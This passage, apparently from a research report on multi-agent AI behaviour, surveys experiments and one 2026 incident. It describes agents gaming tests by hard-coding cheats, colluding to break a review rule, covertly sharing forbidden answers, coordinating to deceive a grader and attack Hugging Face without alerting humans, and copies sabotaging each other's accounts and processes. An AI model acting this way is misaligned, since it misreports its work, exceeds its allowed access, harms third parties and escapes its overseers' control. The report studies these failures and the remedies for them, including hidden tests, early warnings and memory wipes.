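A firm or regulator that discovers collusion might remove the incentive or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies in a task without prices. Two agents checked each other's programming work in repeated episodes. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of the partner's actions. The logs had at least 2,000 characters and each message could contain only 200, so the agents could obey the rule only by rejecting everything. But they earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and most of the work was good, so accepting it usually earned the points.

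Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work in the same episode, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. He saved 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule by accepting each other's work.

| Change after the collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
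|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same cost, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start collusion but not to maintain it. This is a case of lock-in. The agents' memory kept the collusion going. Deleting one part of that memory, such as past messages or private reflections, left collusion in place in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. It ended only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages.

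In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, the agents remembered only their most recent episodes. They kept colluding only while some of the rewarded episodes remained in memory. An agent with a short memory may therefore stop colluding on its own.

When the reward had also stopped, replacing one agent ended joint violations because the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. With a GPT-6-Luna agent left in place, collusion formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

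"Collusion" may be a harsh word for accepting a summary when nobody could have sent the full log. Cahyono accepts that this was a reasonable adaptation at first, and treats only its persistence as the problem. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they had apparently learned that a summary was good enough rather than that they should protect each other.

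The experiment covers one type of task, and the histories came only from pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, which may overstate how persistent the behaviour is. Cahyono also tried a pricing market with Fish and colleagues' prompts, but new agents did not start from competitive prices, so there was no normal behaviour for a disrupted pair to return to. It is therefore still unknown whether high prices persist in the same way.

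### What reduces collusion

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but its effect varies greatly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price. When one agent had less data, the price fell to 1.44. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but did not eliminate collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents chose quantities instead of prices. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

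Few firms would choose a prompt that removes almost all their profit, even if it is effective, and an outsider would find it hard to check what a firm's prompt contains. Asking the model is no substitute for reading the prompt. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead them into collusion, it said it would not.

Changing the agents' payoffs with a penalty worked better in Garra's experiments. The penalty followed a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which the expected damages grow with the overcharge. In that model, such damages lower the price at which a cartel eventually settles, while a fixed fine leaves it unchanged. With the penalty, sellers using the profit prompt charged close to the competitive price, and prices under the two prompts no longer differed significantly.

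Cahyono's unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but the two experiments differ in the penalty as well as the task. Garra's penalty grew with the harm, while Cahyono's was fixed and came after the habit had formed. An explained penalty had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna, which also suggests that an agent may need to know why it is losing money before it changes its behaviour.

Owners and platforms can also change what the agents see and remember. Hiding rivals' prices and summarising past rounds lowered prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, and wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in all of Cahyono's experiments. But a wipe also destroys useful experience, and the collusion can form again if its cause remains. Where a rule is impossible to follow, as in Cahyono's task, it is better to correct the rule or the system around it, because the agents then have no reason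 to break the rule.

The strongest intervention in Garra's study was adding a seller, an "active random entrant" that competed for the same customers. With either prompt, it pushed prices below the competitive level calculated for a market with such an entrant. But the higher prices among three patient copies of one model show that more sellers are not enough if they all behave alike.

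## How one agent's example spreads rule-breaking among copies

In Cahyono's task, agents began to break a rule only when doing so earned them points. Copies can also start breaking a rule because they have seen another copy break it. The influence of seeing what other agents do is called precedent. It can be so strong that, after one teammate's example, copies almost always break a rule they would nearly always follow when working alone.

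### A test that correct code cannot pass

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. For example, a test might expect a function that adds two numbers to return 5 for 2 + 2, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and asked any agent that could not finish the task to stop and explain why. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the test as faulty, while a cheating agent in this example would write code that returned 5 only for 2 + 2.

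Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (each counted once per round it played). Most ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its copies worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put copies in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

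In the first round, when the record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence, given only to teams, which said the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated, and lone agents cheated just as rarely, so the team setting does not explain the difference. The sentence did not permit cheating, and the instructions still prohibited it.

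After a teammate's cheat had appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the example. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and a team working on one of those is more likely both to have a cheat in its record and to cheat again. In a cleaner test, Vaid planted records that differed in how many accepted cheats they contained:

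| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and most of it comes from the first example. It appeared in all five OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had evidently noticed the problem rather than just failed to find a cheat. But this result covers only one Anthropic model in one setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

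### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could influence other agents in two ways. They could take it as permission, because it shows that the group or the system tolerates cheating. Or they could copy it as a way to pass the faulty test, which correct code cannot pass.

To test whether agents treated an accepted cheat as permission, Vaid showed them the same cheat and changed only the information around it. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Deleting the sentence about how acceptance works cut it from 96% to 81% of 84 agents, and deleting the labels instead cut it to 88%. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. Written reasoning can leave out a model's real reasons, so Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels.

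Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of one of the open models, Llama-3.1-8B, using a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed). Agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little evidence.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied cheats that the system had clearly disapproved of. Two thirds of agents cheated even after the audit line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's label, 59 cheated anyway. Those agents had seen an example of code that passed, even though it wasn't approved.

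The agents seem to have copied the idea of cheating from the example, not its code. When Vaid showed a working cheat to agents on their own, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60, and every cheater wrote its own code. In that experiment, it made no difference whether the cheat had no stated source or came from an accepted teammate. The source mattered a little in a later experiment, where all 84 agents cheated when the example came from a teammate and 72 of 84 cheated when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from who had used it.

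An agent can infer from the word "accepted" both that the system tolerates the cheat and that the cheat will succeed, so an agent that cared only about passing would respond to the label too. One of Vaid's variations helps to separate these two influences. The record included a note that the test was known to be faulty but still showed the cheat as accepted, so an agent had no less reason to expect cheating to work. Cheating still fell from 86% to 44% with gpt-4.1, from 61% to 32% with gpt-5.6-terra and from 95% to 81% with gpt-5.6-luna. Agents were therefore probably responding to more than the chance of success.

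The example kept influencing an agent while it stayed in context, but most of the effect disappeared with the conversation, much as in Cahyono's memory wipes. When agents moved on to a different problem and had no teammates' work to look at, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat still cheated. The rate was 32% among agents that had seen no examples on the first problem either. When a fresh copy with the same weights took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if that agent's record had been empty.

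### Warnings, and how far one cheat travels

An honest agent can counter a bad example if it warns the others early enough. In one experiment without labels, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect, perhaps because seeing the code was already enough to persuade the agents.

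However, the same kind of warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. With the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid suggests this may explain what happened in a case study of AI research swarms by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported a cheat to the others but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

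Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that the team receive warnings before work is accepted. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible is a weak remedy. Deleting it from the record might work better because it would remove the method as well as the label, but nobody has tested this in Vaid's setting.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents also posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour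 cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Cheating spread somewhat further when the links were random (34%) than when an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours (26%), but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly, because its six neighbours make up only about 3% of a network's 191 ordinary agents, and 11% cheated in the first round. Some agents probably also cheated because they saw honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though they had seen no one cheat. None cheated in a team of the same size when the record was empty.

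On the second problem, agents in the networks did not cheat in any of their 3,055 submissions. The figures on how cheating spreads therefore come from a single problem, and a planted example evidently does not always lead other agents to cheat. All the experiments also used the same kind of task, a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

### How copies find each other without being told where

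Vaid's teams received a shared record from the start, but copies can also find their own place to exchange forbidden information. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a public wiki that received about 17,000 edits from AI agents in May and June 2026. The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write on it, and they used the wiki mainly to help each other with their tasks.

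The researchers turned this into a game. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model take the same quiz, which asks for one statistic about four US states. The correct answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers, so in every round half the copies have the answer and the other half need it. Every copy can write on a shared wiki and read one page per round. The wiki has no search or list of pages, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's and doesn't mention that the other players are copies.

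The collusion rate is the share of chances to collude that copies took. A copy has one chance in each round where it lacks the answer, and takes it by answering correctly after reading another copy's answer on the wiki. If four copies play four rounds and lack the answer eight times in total, they have eight chances, so two successes make a rate of 25%.

To exchange an answer, two copies have to choose the same title independently, like two strangers who both decide to meet at the main railway station at noon. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such meeting points, and later writers use "salience" for the quality that makes one option stand out. Copies of a model share what Tan and colleagues call default salience, which is whatever stands out to a copy from its prompt and weights before it sees what other copies did. With Qwen3-8B, for example, 51% of titles were the state's name followed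 by "construction occupation share". The same similarity led many of Anthropic's game-building agents to choose the same branch name.

Averaged over five models, the collusion rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. The table also gives the rates the researchers predicted from how pairs behaved.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 16, predicted | 128 copies | 128, predicted |
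|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 72% | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 56% | 87% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 37% | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 31% | 42% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 2% | 13% | 9% |

The models differ so much mainly because their copies post answers at different rates. Holders posted in 86–96% of rounds with the two smallest Qwen models and in 3–7% with the largest.

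### Why pairs predict small groups

The prediction assumes that a copy behaves in a group exactly as it does in a pair, and that only the number of copies holding each answer changes. Let π be the probability that any one holder has posted the answer under the title a copy is about to read, h the number of holders, and u the probability that the copy uses an answer it finds. The chance of collusion is then

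u × [1 − (1 − π)^h]

and the predicted rate is the average over all the copies that need an answer. Some copies also post made-up numbers, which can mislead the others, and the full formula allows for this.

Suppose half the copies look under a popular title, where each holder independently has a 60% chance of posting, and the other half look under titles that nobody else uses. If every copy uses an answer it finds, the expected share of copies using one is 30% with one holder, 42% with two, and almost 50% with eight. The share rises with more holders because a copy needs only one matching page, but it can't pass 50% because half the copies are looking in the wrong place.

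In groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies, the five models' measured rates differed from the predicted rates by a median of 1 to 2 percentage points. The largest error in any group of up to 16 was about 9 points, for Qwen3-14B. The prediction holds only if the pairs have exactly the same set-up as the group. For example, when the researchers changed only how many answers each copy's notes held, the copies chose different titles and the prediction no longer fitted.

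### What a crowded page adds

In groups of 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than the formula predicted. Copies in large groups read pages that many others have already written on, and this precedent changes what some of them do next.

The effect is clearest in Gemma 3 27B. Some copies read a page in the first round, when they need an answer, and don't have one of their own until the second. These copies posted their own answer about 20% of the time in pairs and about 67% of the time in groups of 64. To test whether the page was the cause, Tan and colleagues took real first-round pages from games with 64 copies and placed them in games with two. Posting in these two-copy games rose from 20% to 63%.

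The Gemma copies seemed to post answers because they saw others doing so, rather than simply to return a favour. Notes that gave the answer a copy had needed raised its posting rate from 19% to 42%, but the same notes about a different state, which were no use to it, raised the rate to 65%. Wording also mattered, because the same values given as bare numbers had no such effect. Each new note makes the next copy more likely to post, so the behaviour reinforces itself as the group keeps playing.

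Copies of Qwen3-8B were more likely to give up when they had no example from another copy to follow. In pairs, 72 copies read a page in the first round that had no note from the other copy, and 23 of them later stopped using the wiki and guessed. None of the 28 copies that had found a note did this. Pages without notes are rare in large groups, so almost no copies gave up there. Accounting for this raises the prediction for 128 copies from 75% to 86%, close to the measured 87%. The researchers found this pattern after seeing that their prediction was too low, so the close fit supports the explanation but isn't an independent test of it.

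Some of the extra collusion has other causes. Copies of Qwen3-4B post many invented numbers and prefer a value that several notes agree on. A larger group produces more notes that agree on the true value, so its members pick that value more often.

Knowing that the others are copies can also encourage collusion, at least in small groups. One version of the prompt described the other players as "instances of the same agent", and another described them as "copies of you" with the same weights and instructions. The second wording raised Gemma's collusion rate by 18 points with 4 copies and 11 points with 8, but made little difference with 16 or more. The effect weakened in larger groups mostly because of the number of players stated in the prompt. When the researchers told groups of four that there were 64 players, the second wording had hardly any effect.

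### What the rule and a mixture of models change

Forbidding the exchange reduced it in most models but seldom stopped it. Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule. Removing the rule raised collusion in eight models, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in two. Claude Opus 4.6 changed most. Its copies never colluded under the rule, but without it they settled on one title, posted everything in their notes and colluded in 55% of opportunities. Gemma 3 27B colluded less without the rule, falling from 73% to 62%. The prohibition may have given its copies the idea of sharing, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

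More capable models did not collude more. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly used the wiki, even when nothing forbade it. But the large groups included only open models of up to 27 or 32 billion parameters. Stronger models learn faster from examples in their context, so precedent could affect them differently.

Mixing two models lowered the collusion rate because they found different titles salient. Gemma's favourite title ended in "Construction Employment Share", which Qwen3-8B rarely used, and Gemma never used Qwen's favourite. Two Gemma copies chose the same title with a probability of 0.64, two Qwen copies with 0.30, and one of each with 0.054. In an even mixture, a quarter of random pairs are both Gemma, a quarter both Qwen and half mixed, so the chance of a match is

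0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.26

compared with an average of 0.47 for the two models separately. Each model's copies therefore behave much like a smaller group of their own. In a group of four Qwen and four Gemma copies, the Qwen copies colluded at 40% and the Gemma copies at 50%, close to the 37% and 52% of four copies playing without the other model.

That mixture's overall rate of 45% was lower than for eight copies of either model alone (49% and 62%). With eight copies of each, the rate was 60%, below Gemma's 73% but slightly above Qwen's 58%. Replacing some copies of a model that colludes a lot with another model's therefore reduces this kind of collusion fairly reliably, but adding such copies to a group that colludes less may not help. Mixing works here because the copies have to make the same arbitrary choice before they can collude. Lee's sellers didn't have to do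 this because they could all see each other's prices, and mixing models did not reliably lower prices there.

A wiki that lists its pages would also remove the obstacle. Tan and colleagues left out such a list so that every meeting would depend on salience. This makes their game harder for the copies than the real wiki was.

### The July 2026 message board

The best-documented case of such behaviour outside an experiment on collusion began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started a large cybersecurity evaluation. A team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the case from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models ran with reduced safeguards,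 and the main one involved was an internal research model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, much like Vaid's agents with their faulty test. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed that they could leave each other messages in a shared system. One posted a request for help on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

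The agents worked together mainly to deceive the software that graded them. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for information about the grader.

Whether an agent joined the attack depended mostly on whether it was on the message board at the time. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents there were taking part. One agent then confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, and participation rose to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Agents that arrived later soon joined. Most of the roughly 500 agents that never took part had therefore probably stopped running or were not active on the board during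 the attack, rather than having decided against joining.

Few agents refused on principle, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that identified the activity as malicious and did not take part, and another that limited what it did but carried on. A third noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its reasoning combines the two influences that Vaid tried to separate, the failure of honest attempts and the example of other agents.

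An AI classifier reviewed 100 agents from the peak hour of joining and found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or dividing up work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. So most had a motive of their own and learned from the board how to act on it. But some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, with no benefit to themselves, occasionally under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

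It is hard to know how much of this was due to precedent. METR's data cover only agents that used the board, so they include no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks but no contact. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and was one of the models involved in the attack.

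No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. But objections from other agents could still have an effect. One agent could email a researcher to ask for access to private data, but it first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. The veto came before anyone had sent an email, which is the stage when warnings worked best in Vaid's experiments.

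## How rival agents escalate

The agents on OpenAI's message board copied one another while working towards the same goal. Agents with conflicting goals can also influence each other, and they escalate if each answers a rival's move with a stronger one. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to describe the process in equations during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later research on his equations.

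### Richardson's arms-race equations

Let x and y stand for the arms of two countries, or for the effort that two agents put into obstructing each other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give Richardson's equations for how fast each one changes:

dx/dt = k y − α x + g

dy/dt = l x − β y + h

The response coefficients k and l set how strongly each side reacts to the other's level. The cost coefficients α and β set how strongly expense and fatigue restrain each side as its own level rises. The grievances g and h are constant pushes, whatever the other side does, and are negative for a side that is content.

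Identical rivals have the same coefficients, so k = l and α = β. As with the two Q-learners earlier, adding and subtracting the equations separates what the rivals do together from the gap between them:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − α) × (x + y) + (g + h)

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + α) × (x − y) + (g − h)

The total grows without limit if k is greater than α, but the gap always moves towards a fixed value of (g − h)/(k + α). Identical rivals therefore escalate together, much as the learners in the coordination game moved together to one action.

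The table follows two rivals that both start at zero, with figures calculated from the equations.

| k | α | Grievances, g and h | Effort of each rival after 23 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 4.92 and 4.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 and 0 | 4.94 and 4.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 and 0 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

The rivals escalate only if at least one has a grievance, and the response and cost coefficients determine whether that grievance leads to escalation. Which rival has the grievance makes almost no difference, because the other soon matches its effort. A small grievance can therefore trigger an escalation, but unlike a small head start in the anti-coordination game, it doesn't determine how the agents differ.

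When rivals have different coefficients, escalation runs away if k × l is greater than α × β. This can happen even if one agent reacts weakly, as long as the other reacts strongly enough. But if one agent doesn't react at all, its reaction coefficient is zero, so k × l is zero and escalation can't run away.

Even two contented rivals can end up in a race. With k = 0.5, α = 0.3 and both grievances at −0.01, effort falls if both rivals start just below 0.05 and grows without limit if both start just above it. Richardson concluded from cases like this that much of the behavior people blame on aggressive intentions is defensive.

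The result also depends on what each side reacts to. If each responds only to how far it has fallen behind, effort always settles, because the reaction disappears once the two are level. Richardson rejected this version as a full account of relations between nations because arms races do occur.

Richardson tested the main version of his equations on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The data fitted a value of about 0.73 a year for k − α. At that rate, the part of spending above a base of £195 million doubles roughly every eleven months. The fit looks excellent but has only four data points, and Smith notes that exponential growth could equally come from each country's domestic politics. Later studies found limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real military spending. Richardson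 called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which fits a simple pricing program better than a government.

### The $23.7 million book

Two such programs interacted on Amazon in April 2011. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. The prices of both new copies rose the next day.

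Eisen watched the page and found that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook had started at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook would then have moved to $126.84. A day later, the prices would have been $126.63 and $160.89.

Each daily cycle multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they doubled about every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

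Neither rule looks dangerous alone. Profnath's rule kept its price slightly below bordeebook's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped.

The spiral goes up if the product of the two multipliers is above one and down if it is below one. In the table, profnath's rule stays the same and bordeebook's changes.

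| bordeebook's multiplier | Product of the two | What happens to prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.270589 | 1.2684 | Double about every 3 cycles |
| 1.01 | 1.0083 | Double about every 84 cycles |
| 1.001 | 0.9993 | Halve about every 990 cycles |
| 0.99 | 0.9883 | Halve about every 59 cycles |

Prices switch from falling to rising when the markup passes about 0.17%, so near that point a tiny change in one seller's setting reverses the direction for both. A falling spiral is the undercutting from the earlier Bertrand example, and a program with a sensible minimum price will stop at its cost. (Worry about such a fall can help keep prices high, as the implanted sentences about price wars did with GPT-4.) These two programs evidently had no maximum price. They also had no equivalent of Richardson's cost term, so prices could start climbing without a grievance term, and the starting price affected only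 how long the climb took.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Language-model agents can stop and think, but that doesn't always prevent escalation. In the conflict experiment mentioned near the start, Anthropic told three copies of one model to convert a Python program on a shared machine into another language. Only the target language differed between them. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

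With every model, the copies soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own version and sabotage the rest. They disabled one another's accounts, left background programs that kept shutting down their rivals' processes, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work. The sabotage became more aggressive as the episode went on.

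The agents behaved much like Richardson's identical rivals. Their instructions differed in a single item, which made their goals incompatible but didn't cast any of them as attacker or victim. Each copy took defensive steps that looked like attacks to the other two.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: force, if one agent locked the others out of the machine; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict; and unsettled, if time ran out first. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most conflicts ended within two hours, and with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

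Anthropic disagrees that more capable models are also more restrained, although the final outcomes alone suggest they are. Copies of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked their rivals out before any truce, and in some episodes they later reversed this and made peace. The 98% describes only how the episodes ended, so it leaves out this earlier behavior.

A more capable agent is better at working out that its rivals are following their own instructions, but it also takes control of a machine faster. An older model's clumsy attack may leave its rivals able to respond, while a stronger model can win before the agents have discussed the problem. In a real system, a lockout might do its damage before the agents apologise.

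Anthropic suspects that a peaceful ending is more likely if a model consistently considers how the other agents see the situation, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. Anthropic also suspects it helps if an agent that can work without supervision has the judgement to stop and ask a human when its instructions turn out to conflict.

Agents can do similar damage without attacking anyone. In the job-queue experiment described earlier, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. A feedback loop may have contributed, since a crowded queue gives each agent a reason to ask more often, which crowds the queue further. But Anthropic attributes the flood of requests mainly to conformity. Many copies may have chosen the same aggressive tactic at once without responding to one another.

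### Attacking first

A much simpler experiment isolates the decision to start a conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a model choose each round whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. The game ended at the first attack or after ten rounds. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 20 games under each of four conditions.

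| Condition | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81% | 0.5 |
| Two agents told that there are exactly ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

A known ending is destructive because nobody can punish an attack in the last round. If both agents expect an attack in that round, neither has a reason to wait in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Many agents set out this argument in their private notes.

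Adding a third agent may make an attack more likely largely because there is one more agent that could attack. If each agent has a 41% chance of attacking, at least one attacks in 65% of games with two agents and 79% of games with three, which is close to the actual result. This is only a rough estimate, since the models differed greatly in how often they attacked.

With two agents and an unknown number of rounds, almost every attack came in the first round. If neither agent attacked then, they nearly always stayed peaceful until the end. This was also true when the agents could send messages, although neither could read one until the second round. The messages themselves therefore cannot explain most of the drop from 65% to 42.5%. Knowing they could communicate later must have made agents less likely to attack at the start.

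The game in Chupilkin's experiment ended with the first attack, so the experiment shows what triggers a conflict but not how it grows. Simulated international crises run over many turns, so they can show both.

### Nuclear crises between language models

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models in a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues escalated, often suddenly, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The war game predates the current models.

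Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two players led rival nuclear powers and chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a full nuclear attack on cities. Before acting, each player announced what it intended to do and was free to lie. In later turns, each could see what the other had announced and done.

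In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The games between copies had very different outcomes:

| Both sides played by | First nuclear move | Length of the game |
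|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Turn 1 | 9 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | Turn 6 | 40 turns, the maximum |

The GPT-5.2 copies never did more than announce that they were considering nuclear weapons, even though one of them slowly lost territory throughout the game. In the Claude game, although one copy wrote that the two sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, it then ordered multiple nuclear strikes, reasoning that rivals worldwide would otherwise learn that pressure worked.

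These three games are weak evidence about the models, since each was played only once, in a different scenario. The copies also had different armies and portrayed different leaders. The Claude copy's fear of looking weak closely followed its prompt's warning that backing down would set off challenges around the world. But the GPT-5.2 copies received a similar warning about their allies and still held back.

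GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, its highest move was typically to deploy tactical nuclear weapons, and it lost all four games against other models. With one, it typically climbed to the threat of a strategic strike or beyond, and it won six of eight. Both sides in a game faced the same deadline, so this is a difference between runs. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios. In one scenario, both leaders were told that they could survive only through decisive nuclear action, which could by itself explain much of the escalation.

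### How much of this was escalation?

The rules of Payne's game also encouraged force. The side that took the stronger action gained territory in proportion to how much stronger its action was, and it won the game if its lead grew large enough. In Richardson's terms, the design gave both players a high response coefficient.

Under another rule, the software sometimes replaced a player's choice at nuclear levels with an option one to three steps higher, and only that player knew it was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that none of them lowered a player's choice. Three games ended in full nuclear war, two of them because an accident replaced a lower option that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Payne reports this too, but his totals for each model still include the accidents.

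The 95% figure needs careful interpretation for two more reasons. It includes every option ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of those are only threats. It is also a share of games, so a long game counts even if it contains only one such move. According to the critique, these options made up at most 11% of any model's actions.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they removed the opponent. They asked eight models what a state should do in 76 crisis scenarios, varying the state and the wording, and gave each model every prompt five times. Each prompt was a single question with fixed options. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers and a nuclear threat in 8–22%, depending on the model.

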